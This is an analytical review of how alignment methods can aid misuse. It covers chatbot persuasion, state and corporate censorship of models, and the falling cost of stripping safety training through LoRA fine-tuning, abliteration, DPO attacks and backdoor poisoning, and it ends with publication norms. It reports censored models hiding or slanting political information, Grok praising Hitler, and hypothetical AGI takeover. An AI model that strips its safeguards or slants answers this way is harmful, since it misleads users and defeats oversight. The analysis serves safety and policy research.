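The number of people who engage can matter more than how much each one is persuaded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the people a campaign contacts would talk to its chatbot for nine minutes, and 20% would read a short message. If the chatbot moves its users by 9 points and the message moves its readers by 6, average opinion among everyone contacted shifts by 0.09 points with the chatbot and 1.2 with the message. Better persuasion training can't make up that difference, and after a month the two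 formats may be about equally effective per person reached.

The experiments measured agreement with policy statements immediately after an argument for one side. They did not measure votes, donations or purchases, and nobody argued the other side, as an opponent would in an election. The sample was not representative of the UK, although weighting it by age, sex and education hardly changed the main results.

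When the *Science* study came out, AISI wrote that there was "currently little evidence" of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. That statement is now a year old, and covert campaigns are hard to observe, so it offers only weak reassurance about the present. A campaign that builds its own chatbot must find people willing to talk to it, but a government or developer that controls a popular assistant already has an audience.

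## Using alignment methods for censorship and political control

A government or company that controls a popular assistant can use it for political ends without breaking its safety training. It can choose what the assistant should refuse and which answers the judges prefer, then train the assistant in the ordinary way. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit". Alignment usually means making a model behave in line with human intentions and values, but the methods don't determine whose. As they improve, they also give a malicious owner firmer control over what a model will say.

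Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from manipulation, which distorts it. Users are less likely to notice manipulation because a slanted answer looks like any other. The persuasion experiments suggest that conversations with a model can shift opinions. The paper focuses on governments and the companies that train large models, since smaller groups that fine-tune a model reach fewer people.

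### Three layers of control

A developer can impose political values by filtering the pretraining data, by training the model afterwards, or by controlling the running service. Ball and Hackemann compare these options:

| | Pretraining filters | Post-training | Run-time controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pretraining pipeline | Model weights | Running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
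| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

A developer can filter pretraining data to suppress a topic, by deleting documents that contain certain keywords, or to suppress a view, by using a classifier to delete documents that express it. The model can't repeat the missing information unless someone supplies it later. The "very high" cost of this method comes mostly from training a new model. Filtering adds little to the cost if the developer is about to train one anyway, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they filtered out hazardous biology.

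In post-training, a developer can suppress a topic with comparisons that rank a refusal above an answer, or slant the model's answers with comparisons that rank the official account above an independent one. Suppose a model would give an independent account of a protest 80% of the time and the official account 20% of the time. If the official account's reward is higher by $3\beta$, the formula for the RLHF optimum raises the official account's share to 83%. The two accounts can be equally fluent, so the model's writing needn't get worse. With Constitutional AI, the developer can produce the same changes just by rewriting the principles. The changes persist in every copy of the weights, though further training can undo them.

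A developer can control a model's output at run time, without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede each conversation) or adding a filter that reads questions and answers. Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Run-time controls take effect immediately, but only on the developer's own service.

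### China's rules for developers

China is the clearest documented case. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require public AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The measures prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it and correct the model, for example through further training. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment.

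In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that AI companies in China had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gave safe answers. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party (quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances*, 2024). A longer extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) adds that companies had to cut off users who asked improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day.

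The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets much lower minimums. Developers need at least 2,000 questions to test the model's output, another 500 that it should refuse, and another 500 that it should answer. Under the standard's reference method, a model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs and history, among other subjects, so a model that avoided politics altogether would fail.

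The standard covers all three layers. It requires developers to filter training data and screen what users type, and it suggests measures for the model itself, including safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Many of the 31 risks it lists, such as discrimination, defamation and invasion of privacy, could appear in any company's safety policy. The list also includes incitement to subvert state power, which developers test for and train against in the same way. This strongly supports Ball and Hackemann's claim that the methods work for any purpose. It is weaker evidence of what companies do, because the standard's translators at Georgetown University consider it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements.

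### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

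Chinese training data could explain some of this, since decades of censorship have removed material from the Chinese internet. But the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on less sensitive questions, and it was much larger than the gap between Chinese and English prompts to the same model. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate, and that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

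Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused these requests in English.

| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
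|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused the same request much more often when it concerned China, which general caution can't explain. They also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54% and 24% respectively. Similarly, earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors removed posts that could lead to collective action more readily than posts that only criticised the government.

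The models applied this distinction between criticism and mobilisation crudely. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, although three of the four correctly labelled such requests as non-mobilising 95% of the time when asked to classify them. In Chinese, the models often referred the user to official channels or hedged heavily instead of openly refusing. These deflections made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

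At least some of this censorship is in the models' weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and carried over to models distilled from it (trained to imitate its answers). A filter on DeepSeek's own service would not have caused this.

A government can also influence models whose developers it doesn't control. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text matching Chinese state-scripted or state-curated news in 3.1 million documents of a public training dataset, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then further pretrained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 state-scripted articles. Almost 80% of the time, the new model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the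 original model's. Ball and Hackemann include this kind of influence in their case, but it works through the text available for training and needs no alignment method. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional.

### Grok and American political pressure

Ball and Hackemann's main example of a company acting on its own is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Drawing on press reports from 2025, they write that Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with and that the model's tone soon shifted. Grok also promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa, which they describe as deliberate realignment to serve Musk's political agenda, apparently through the system prompt. Waight and colleagues say more cautiously that xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a specific political topic, which doesn't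 establish who wanted the change or why.

The Grok case also shows how imprecise a system prompt can be. According to Ball and Hackemann, updates that included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led Grok to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust's death toll.

Ball and Hackemann also report that the Trump administration has pressed American companies to change their models, for instance by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. The evidence is weaker than for China because it consists of press reports of pressure, not measurements of models before and after that pressure. They think the US constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship, but might protect a company that chose to slant its own model.

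### Alignment research or control over a product?

One objection to the toolkit argument is that censorship depends on power over developers, whatever methods they use. A government can ban a chatbot, and keyword filters are much older than language models. xAI apparently needed only to edit a prompt to change what its chatbot said.

Even the prompt relies on alignment training, because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. China's pass marks require a model to refuse 95% of one set of questions and no more than 5% of another. Keyword filters would struggle to do this, since a filter that blocked every mention of Taiwan would also block harmless geography questions. Safety researchers face the same problem of selective refusal when they train models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar, so progress on it is directly useful to censors.

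Research on jailbreaks has a similar effect. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view of jailbreaks as a "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. Liu and colleagues found that rewording could recover many answers that Chinese models had refused. Better defences against jailbreaks would make both those answers and instructions for making weapons harder to get. Control over the product makes censorship possible, but alignment research can make it more precise and harder to evade.

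### What counts as misuse?

All alignment suppresses or changes some outputs, and Reboot's essay *AI Alignment is Censorship* concludes from this that all alignment is censorship. The essay is a useful reminder that companies exercise power when they set a model's rules, but its definition is too broad to distinguish hiding a massacre from withholding instructions for a bomb.

Ball and Hackemann propose a narrower test. They count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decisions.

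The human-rights condition works well in clear cases. A model that conceals the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 denies people access to information about their own history without protecting anyone from harm. The condition helps less where societies disagree, as Ball and Hackemann admit in the case of hate speech. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights allows laws to limit rights for the sake of morality and public order "in a democratic society", so people can accept the declaration and still disagree about a particular restriction. In the United States, conservative critics who have described companies' limits on hate speech and misinformation as censorship could appeal to human rights, and so could Ball and Hackemann, who treat the government's pressure to remove diversity instructions as political interference.

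The private-interest condition would cover an owner who secretly slanted a chatbot towards their own politics. Read literally, it would also cover a company whose unpublished rules make its assistant overcautious to avoid lawsuits or bad press. Ball and Hackemann don't say how much harm to users is enough to count.

Researchers can measure whether a refusal depends on politics without first agreeing on values. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a request and treating a fall in refusals as a sign of censorship. Liu and colleagues similarly change the place names in requests. Neither test establishes the motive for a refusal. The American models, for example, also refused more often when a request concerned China, possibly because organising a petition there could put the user in danger.

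### Would the remedies work?

Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards would cause serious harm. They propose audits, competition between models, public education and more reflection by researchers.

Proponents of audits want companies to disclose their alignment policies and data, at least to independent auditors. That won't help if the government is the censor, so they also call for standard tests that outsiders can run without the developer's cooperation. The tests would have to look for more than refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) studied 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models and found that censorship usually took the form of either refusals or selective omissions, but rarely both. Auditors would also have to test in several languages, because Chinese models deflect so much in Chinese,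 and repeat the tests often, because a developer can change a system prompt at any time. Publishing a list of suppressed topics might also help a censor find topics it had missed.

Competition lets users compare answers and leave a model they distrust. It helps least where censorship is strictest, as in China, which blocks Western chatbots according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). Competing models can also share a slant if their developers train them on the same state-influenced text. Still, Noels and colleagues found that models' censorship was mostly tailored to their provider's home audience, which suggests that comparing models from different countries would expose much of it.

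The case for educating the public rests on studies in which short lessons helped people recognise misinformation. Recognising a false claim is easier than noticing that an answer has left something out, so those results may not apply to censorship. Education would probably work best if it taught people to ask several models the same question, which requires access to those models.

Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of impact statements from a 2020 machine-learning conference, which found that most authors discussed impacts superficially and stressed the benefits of their work. They also criticise the 2026 guidelines of the conference that accepted their own paper, which let many authors use a stock sentence instead of discussing consequences. More candid statements would warn readers about how a method could be used, but a government could still adopt it, so reflection matters mainly if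 it changes what researchers build or release.

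## Does alignment research make adversaries cheaper?

How much a piece of alignment research contributes to misuse depends on what an adversary could have done without it. Counterfactual cost is what the adversary would have to spend if that research did not exist. The saving from the research is

$$S = C_{\text{without}} - C_{\text{with}},$$

where each $C$ is the cost of the cheapest route to the same result, without the research and with it.

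A new method can't save an adversary more than the cost of the best existing alternative. If supervised fine-tuning already removes a model's refusals for $2.50, a free method that does equally well saves $2.50. A method that gives a better result can save much more, even if it costs more to run. In an invented example, an adversary wants a model that never refuses and still writes good code. The old method costs $3 but damages the model's coding, which costs another $300 to repair. A new method that costs $20 and does no damage saves $283.

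### What an adversary pays for

An adversary needs a capable model, the know-how to change it, training data, computing power, and access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. The model costs far more than the rest. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) estimates that pretraining the 65-billion-parameter Llama took the equivalent of more than 100 years on one graphics processor (GPU). Removing the safety training from the similarly sized Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes on one GPU. Adversaries rarely pay for pretraining, because companies publish weights. Alignment research has done little to make pretraining cheaper, but it has made the published chat models better at following instructions, and adversaries get that improvement for free.

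Alignment research has probably contributed most to know-how. Its papers explain which objectives work and why, and other people turn the findings into tools. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes how hobbyists turned the refusal direction, published by Arditi and colleagues, into a procedure they called abliteration. Later versions deleted several directions or adapted to a model's architecture. Someone who downloads a finished model needs almost no know-how, and a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals was public within 20 days.

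The research has also reduced the amount of data an adversary needs. Work on training assistants found that a modest set of good examples is enough, and Volkov assumed that the same holds for misaligning a model. Adversaries can also take harmful requests from published safety tests such as AdvBench, which Russinovich and colleagues used to train most of their unaligned models.

Most of the reduction in computing costs comes from work outside alignment research. According to Volkov, LoRA cuts the number of parameters to train by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, storing the weights at lower precision cuts their size to a quarter, and faster code for the attention mechanism cuts training time to an eighth. Engineers developed these techniques to make all fine-tuning more efficient. Deleting the refusal direction is an exception, because it came from safety research and needs no training.

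Adversaries' access to models depends on what companies release and sell. Alignment research may indirectly widen that access by making companies that trust their safety training more willing to publish weights, but nobody seems to have measured this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls the removal of safety training "far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public". It is irreversible, but the difference in price is small. Yoon and colleagues paid OpenAI at most $1.70 per model for their attack, less than the $17.42 and $37.95 that *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives as the cost of training on two ordinary instruction datasets. Open weights help an adversary mainly because no provider can reject a training job or close the account.

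### From $200 to a single prompt

Meta put Llama 2-Chat through extensive safety training before releasing it in 2023. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid that training in the largest version with one GPU and less than $200, as they report in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests in a test they wrote, and the modified model refused 5. The modified model scored 63% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 62% for the original. They used only supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, and mentioned DPO, a preference-training method, as a direction for future work.

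The $200 covered generating the training data and renting the GPU, but not the engineer's time. A year later, Volkov removed the safety training from Llama 3 70B for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version for less than $0.50. Those figures cover only the GPU, because the dataset was left over from the earlier project. The apparent 80-fold drop in price for a 70-billion-parameter model is therefore not a like-for-like comparison. The training also produces a small add-on file that anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama 3, so later users pay almost nothing.

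Volkov also estimated the GPU time needed to remove safety training from models with roughly equal general knowledge. It fell from more than 200 hours (projected) for a 65-billion-parameter model in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and 5 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024, a reduction by a factor of at least 2,400. Better pretraining explains a factor of about 8, if training time is proportional to model size. The remaining factor of about 300 comes from more efficient fine-tuning and smaller training jobs. Alignment research partly explains the smaller jobs, since it helped show that few examples are enough, but it explains little of the other gains.

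The number of examples needed fell early. An earlier project in Volkov's series used about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs, and Lermen and colleagues' dataset had about 5,000. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), 100 harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo produce the kinds of harmful content OpenAI had trained its models to withhold. The experiment that Stanford HAI described, which cost $0.20, needed only ten. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring what a model can do without its safeguards, uses 51 harmful requests with well-written answers.

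In 2026, GRP-Obliteration needed only one harmful request, and the attack by Yoon and colleagues used ten harmless preference pairs. On open-weight models, where no provider sets a minimum number of examples, even one harmless pair had a substantial effect. Going from ten examples to one saves an attacker very little. The more important change since 2023 is that neither new attack needs anyone to supply a harmful answer.

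### What each use would cost without alignment methods

The table compares each use with the best alternative an adversary would have without alignment methods. Alignment methods here include preference training, reinforcement learning with a judge, and contrasts between a base model and its aligned version. Supervised fine-tuning, prompting and keyword filters count as alternatives.

| Use | Best alternative | Measured gain from alignment methods | Strength of the evidence |
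|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from open weights | Supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples | Feng and colleagues: more harmful answers and 25% less loss of ordinary performance | Fairly good: equal computing budgets, but small models |
| Removing refusals through a service that screens data | Supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples | Yoon and colleagues: attack success 21 to 40 points higher than with an obedient persona | Fairly good: direct comparison, but on one small open model |
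| Reversing a model without training | Contrasting a base model with itself | Zhou and colleagues: 6 to 10 points more harmful answers | Moderate: four pairs of small models |
| Planting a backdoor in a developer's model | Poisoning supervised training data | Rando and Tramèr: the backdoor reaches topics the attacker didn't poison, but is harder to create | Limited: one study |
| Recovering unlearned knowledge | Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples | None measured | No matched comparison |
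| Attacking other models | Prompting an untrained model | Beutel and colleagues: prompt-injection success rises from 2% to between 32% and 42% | Strong that training helps, weak that it had to come from alignment research |
| Persuading people | Prompting a chat model to use facts | Hackenburg and colleagues: 2.3 points for Llama models, about 0.6 for commercial ones | Strong for replies chosen during a conversation |
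| Censoring answers | Keyword filters and bans | None measured | No matched comparison |

Alignment methods seem to help most when the adversary faces an obstacle, such as a data screen or a well-defended target. Someone who has the model's weights and only wants to stop it from refusing gains less, because other methods already do this effectively with few resources.

The second row has the clearest evidence that a preference method gives attackers something new. Yoon and colleagues took the ten questions from Xie and colleagues' supervised attack and adapted them to work with DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 63% with DPO and 4% with the supervised version. With LoRA, the rates were 85% and 10%. Another supervised attack, which gives the model an absolutely obedient persona, did better than the first supervised attack, at 24%, or 64% with LoRA. However, its artificial set-up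 looks less like an ordinary customer's request.

A further test on GPT-4o suggests that DPO worked better mainly because it penalises refusals directly, which supervised fine-tuning can't do because it has no rejected answers. The rejected answer in each DPO pair was a refusal, and when the researchers replaced it with an ordinary answer, the success rate fell from 59% to 21%.

### Shared tools and judges

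These savings would be more worrying if each improvement in alignment methods also helped adversaries. One reason to expect this is that both sides use the same tools. Russinovich and colleagues ran GRP-Obliteration on TRL, a public library for preference training, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They adapted the judge's scoring from SEMA, a method for training attacker models, so a reward written for one adversarial use worked for another after modest changes. They also used the public safety tests to check whether their attack had worked.

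Alignment training methods can be used to build adversarial AI with almost no changes. In the safety training that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe, the refusal is the preferred answer. Yoon and colleagues made the refusal the rejected answer and used the same DPO objective, which OpenAI sold as a standard service. A change that makes DPO more stable or lets it learn from fewer pairs would help both safety developers and adversaries.

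But this is true of most improvements to machine learning. A faster GPU also helps everyone, and companies use the same libraries to train models for mathematics and customer service. Adversaries benefit from alignment research because they can use the same tools, but we can't infer from this how much of that benefit they would have gotten without the research.

### Did RLHF make AI more useful to everyone?

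Alignment research could also help adversaries by making models more useful in general. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, responded to this concern in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post from shortly after the release of ChatGPT. He argued that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF for commercial purposes at the time. In his view, RLHF was becoming more important, but it was also becoming more certain that somebody would have developed it anyway. He also expected safety research to account for only a small part of AI progress, because few people did it and they weren't trying to speed it up.

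Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. Habryka saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had attracted roughly $10 billion in extra AI investment, an increase of 2% to 5% by Habryka's estimate of the total. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Both sets of numbers are informal, and the disagreement is smaller than it first appears, since even Habryka's highest figure is under four months.

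Their main disagreement was over whether supervised training on good conversations would have worked as well. OpenAI had released two models that allow a rough comparison. According to a commenter, text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, while text-davinci-003 was also trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano considered the difference between them real but modest. Others in the discussion pointed out that the newer model might have had different pretraining data or other improvements. Because the older model also learned from human ratings, the comparison shows at most what a reward model and reinforcement learning add, not how well OpenAI would have done without preference data.

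Habryka later cited Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, whose erratic behaviour seemed to make it commercially unviable, as evidence that supervised training wasn't enough. This would be good evidence if Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, but Habryka was relying on another forum user's guess that it had.

Even if RLHF was inevitable, its early development could still have mattered. When a commenter argued that inevitable work must be neutral at best, Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". This applies to harm as well, since if RLHF made useful assistants available a few weeks early, adversaries got them early too.

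### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung extend the same concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical future AI that is better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. If such a system's goals differ from ours, it may try to take control, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it does what its operators want, they could use it to take control themselves. Alignment would then reduce the risk of a catastrophic takeover by AI but increase the risk of one by the people operating it.

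They don't think this follows from the definition of alignment. A system aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would have nobody left to harm. Alignment can also be partial, and either static or dynamic. A statically aligned system has the goals its operators hold now, whereas a dynamically aligned one adapts as their goals change. Dynamic alignment is more useful for misuse, because someone carrying out a long plan needs a system that follows each new instruction. Static alignment makes such misuse harder, but it can turn into misalignment when people's goals change.

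They conclude that, in practice, many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to give accurate answers to dangerous questions. Harmlessness training works against this, but they argue that a model without helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous in the first place. Corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system's goals, also lets someone with bad aims redirect it. They quote the developers of Constitutional AI, who acknowledged in 2022 that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

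They identify robustness research as one exception. Its purpose is to keep a model's behaviour stable under hostile inputs without changing the model's goals, so they see no equally direct route from it to catastrophic misuse. It can still help a censor whose model already has the wrong goals. They also concede that a highly capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, if developers could reliably give it that goal.

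The argument is persuasive about alignment as a whole, because a powerful system that nobody can direct is hard to misuse deliberately. It is less informative about the effect of any particular piece of research. The comparison is between alignment and no alignment at all, but companies need models that do what customers ask, and would have looked for ways to build them even if nobody had worried about safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and note that they examined only a few techniques.

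### Base models never refused

The simplest objection to blaming alignment research is that the first language models had no refusals to remove. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested how often automated attacks could make three models produce toxic words by adding up to 30 tokens to a conversation. When the tokens followed the question, the stronger attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, neither of which had safety training. It succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with such training.

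By this measure, alignment made adversaries' work harder. Carlini and colleagues warn that the low figure partly reflects weak attacks, since brute force could find successful inputs where the existing attacks failed. Still, someone who spends $2.50 to strip refusals from Llama 3 is paying to remove an obstacle that alignment research created. Volkov noted in 2024 that most open-weight models had no safety training, so they never had this obstacle.

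Plain fine-tuning can also turn a base model into an assistant that rarely refuses. In their forum post *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues report that other people released "uncensored" versions of Llama 2 during the research. Most had trained the base model to follow instructions, using data without any refusals. The resulting models refused slightly more often than the researchers' own, but they answered the large majority of harmful prompts. The comparison was informal, but it comes close to a direct observation of the counterfactual, because these builders had no safety training to undo and used no preference training of their own.

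General research on reinforcement learning would probably have supplied most of the remaining tools. PPO came from that field, and GRPO from work on mathematics. Habryka's best counterargument is that before ChatGPT, the only capabilities-focused lab besides OpenAI that had set up its own RLHF process was Anthropic, which many former OpenAI employees had joined. Alignment researchers may therefore have brought these methods to language models earlier than others would have. That head start matters less now that many companies use reinforcement learning to teach models reasoning and programming.

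Alignment research also produces defences. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), training one model with GRPO and a written safety policy cut its average harmfulness score across four tests from 19.3 to 5.6, with no loss of general ability. Such gains help most when a company hosts the model, because an adversary with the weights can undo them. The title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) summarises the problem for open models. *Fool's Gold* proposes a defence based on deception. Removing a model's refusals does not determine what its answers will say, so a defence could make those answers misleading instead of trying to preserve the refusals.

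### Why adversaries prefer a chat model

A base model is still a poor substitute for a chat model with its refusals removed, because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Carlini and colleagues think this is probably because internet text contains few examples of an instruction followed by a suitable response. A user can work around this with careful prompts, but that takes skill and the results are less reliable.

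Teaching a base model to follow simple instructions is cheap. Stanford's Alpaca project did this for a 7-billion-parameter model in 24 GPU-hours, which would cost under $80 at the hourly rate implied by Volkov's figures. However, Alpaca's example answers came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so this apparent alternative to preference training depended partly on the results of preference training.

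Modern chat models also have extensive training in reasoning, using tools and completing long tasks. An adversary who removes the refusals keeps most of what this training added, while one who starts from a base model would have to reproduce it. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which studies the downsides of safety training using models whose refusals were removed by abliteration, notes that this method may reduce general ability and that further fine-tuning can restore it. Repairing such a model is still likely to be much easier than building an equally good one from a base model.

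Whether the base-model objection succeeds depends on what counts as alignment research. If the term covers everything that makes a model follow instructions, alignment research produced much of what makes a chat model useful to an adversary, but if it covers only training to refuse, it produced the obstacle the adversary has to remove. Developers have used preference training to teach models both to follow instructions and to refuse, often in the same training run, so the most useful comparison is between models made helpful with preference training and models made helpful without it.

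### A test of counterfactual cost

Existing experiments mostly measure how often a modified model complies with harmful requests. To measure how much alignment methods save an adversary, researchers would have to compare the cost of reaching the same result with and without them. They could give two groups the same base model and the same task, such as solving a set of security exercises in an isolated environment. One group could use any published method, while the other could use only general methods, such as prompting and supervised fine-tuning, with no examples from preference-trained models. The saving would be the difference in what the groups spent to reach the same success rate, including the cost of skilled people's time.

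*Ablating Safety* (2026) provides part of this design. It sets out a common procedure for comparing ways of removing safety training, with base models and ordinary prompting as baselines. It tests refusals, performance on security tasks and general ability. It lacks a price for each route and a group that can't use alignment methods.

A fair comparison would also require both groups to tune their methods equally carefully. Otherwise, the experiment would measure effort instead of the value of the methods. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* automatically searches for good training settings because small differences in them can determine whether a supposedly tamper-resistant safeguard fails. Both groups would also need to use the same setting for whether a model reasons before answering. *Fool's Gold* notes that this can change the outcome of an attack, yet tests of tampering rarely report it.

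Alignment research would have saved adversaries little on that task if the restricted group reached the same success rate for a similar price, and a lot if the group needed ten times as much money or never reached that rate. Researchers should repeat the test on larger models, because the gap between a base model and a chat model may grow as developers add more training after pretraining. They should also test persuasion and censorship separately, because success on a security exercise does not predict success on those tasks.

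Such an experiment would measure how much the methods help adversaries, but not how soon someone else would have invented them. Historical evidence could help estimate that, especially cases where groups with no interest in safety independently developed a similar method. DPO and GRPO are already in public libraries, so adversaries have access to them whatever the estimate. The estimate matters more for an unpublished method, because withholding it could keep adversaries' costs up only until someone else finds it.

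## How laboratories should decide what to publish

A laboratory that has found a new way to remove refusals or attack other models can choose how much to publish. It can announce the finding, explain the method, release the code and data, or release a trained model. Each option leaves an adversary with less work than the one before.

| What the laboratory releases | What an adversary still needs | Who gains most |
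|---|---|---|
| The finding | A method, code, data and computing power | Experts who can work out the rest |
| The method | Code, data and computing power | Engineers who can build from a description |
| Code and data | Computing power and some skill | People who can run software but not design it |
| The trained model | Hardware to run it | Almost anyone |

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why the people who gain most differ from row to row. Publication matters most to people skilled enough to use a result but not to have found it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". A state with its own AI researchers may be above the zone, and a petty fraudster may be below it. Publishing code brings less skilled people into the zone, and publishing trained weights brings in people who couldn't afford the training.

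Publishing a model's weights, rather than only a description of how it was trained, helps an adversary more when the training is expensive. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model can cost as little as a few dollars, so a ready-made copy mainly saves an adversary time and the need for skill. Training GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker model, took far more compute, so its weights would help an adversary much more than a description would.

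### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The kinds he distinguishes include data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, and idea hazards, which come from general ideas. A general idea may be all that a capable developer needs, and sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible.

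Withholding code reduces a data hazard but not an idea hazard. The full title of the GRP-Obliteration paper states that a single unlabelled prompt can unalign a language model, and a skilled reader could start work from that alone.

An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially effective attack that is already public. This shortens an adversary's search through the many possible attacks. A literature review that ranks known attacks by success rate could do this without containing anything new.

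Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. GPT-Red attracted attention in a similar way. The Next Web called it a "super-hacker" that worked so well OpenAI refused to release it.

Bostrom lists these hazards without estimating how common they are or comparing them with the benefits of openness. A laboratory can use the list to identify a risk, but it still has to weigh that risk against what defenders would gain from publication.

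### Can defenders use the information?

Shevlane and Dafoe compare what attackers and defenders gain from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result anyway or can't apply it. Defenders gain little if they already know about the problem, if no good fix exists, or if the fix is too expensive to adopt widely.

Disclosing a software flaw is usually better than keeping it secret. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Computer security researchers therefore tend to warn the company, wait for a patch and then publish.

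Physical locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings worldwide. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Open-weight models are even harder to fix than locks because the developer can't recall the copies, and the people who would have to install a safer version include attackers, who prefer the unsafe one. Publishing a new unalignment method can help developers design their next model or decide whether to release it, but it can't protect models that people have already downloaded. Developers can fix hosted models centrally, as website owners can fix their sites.

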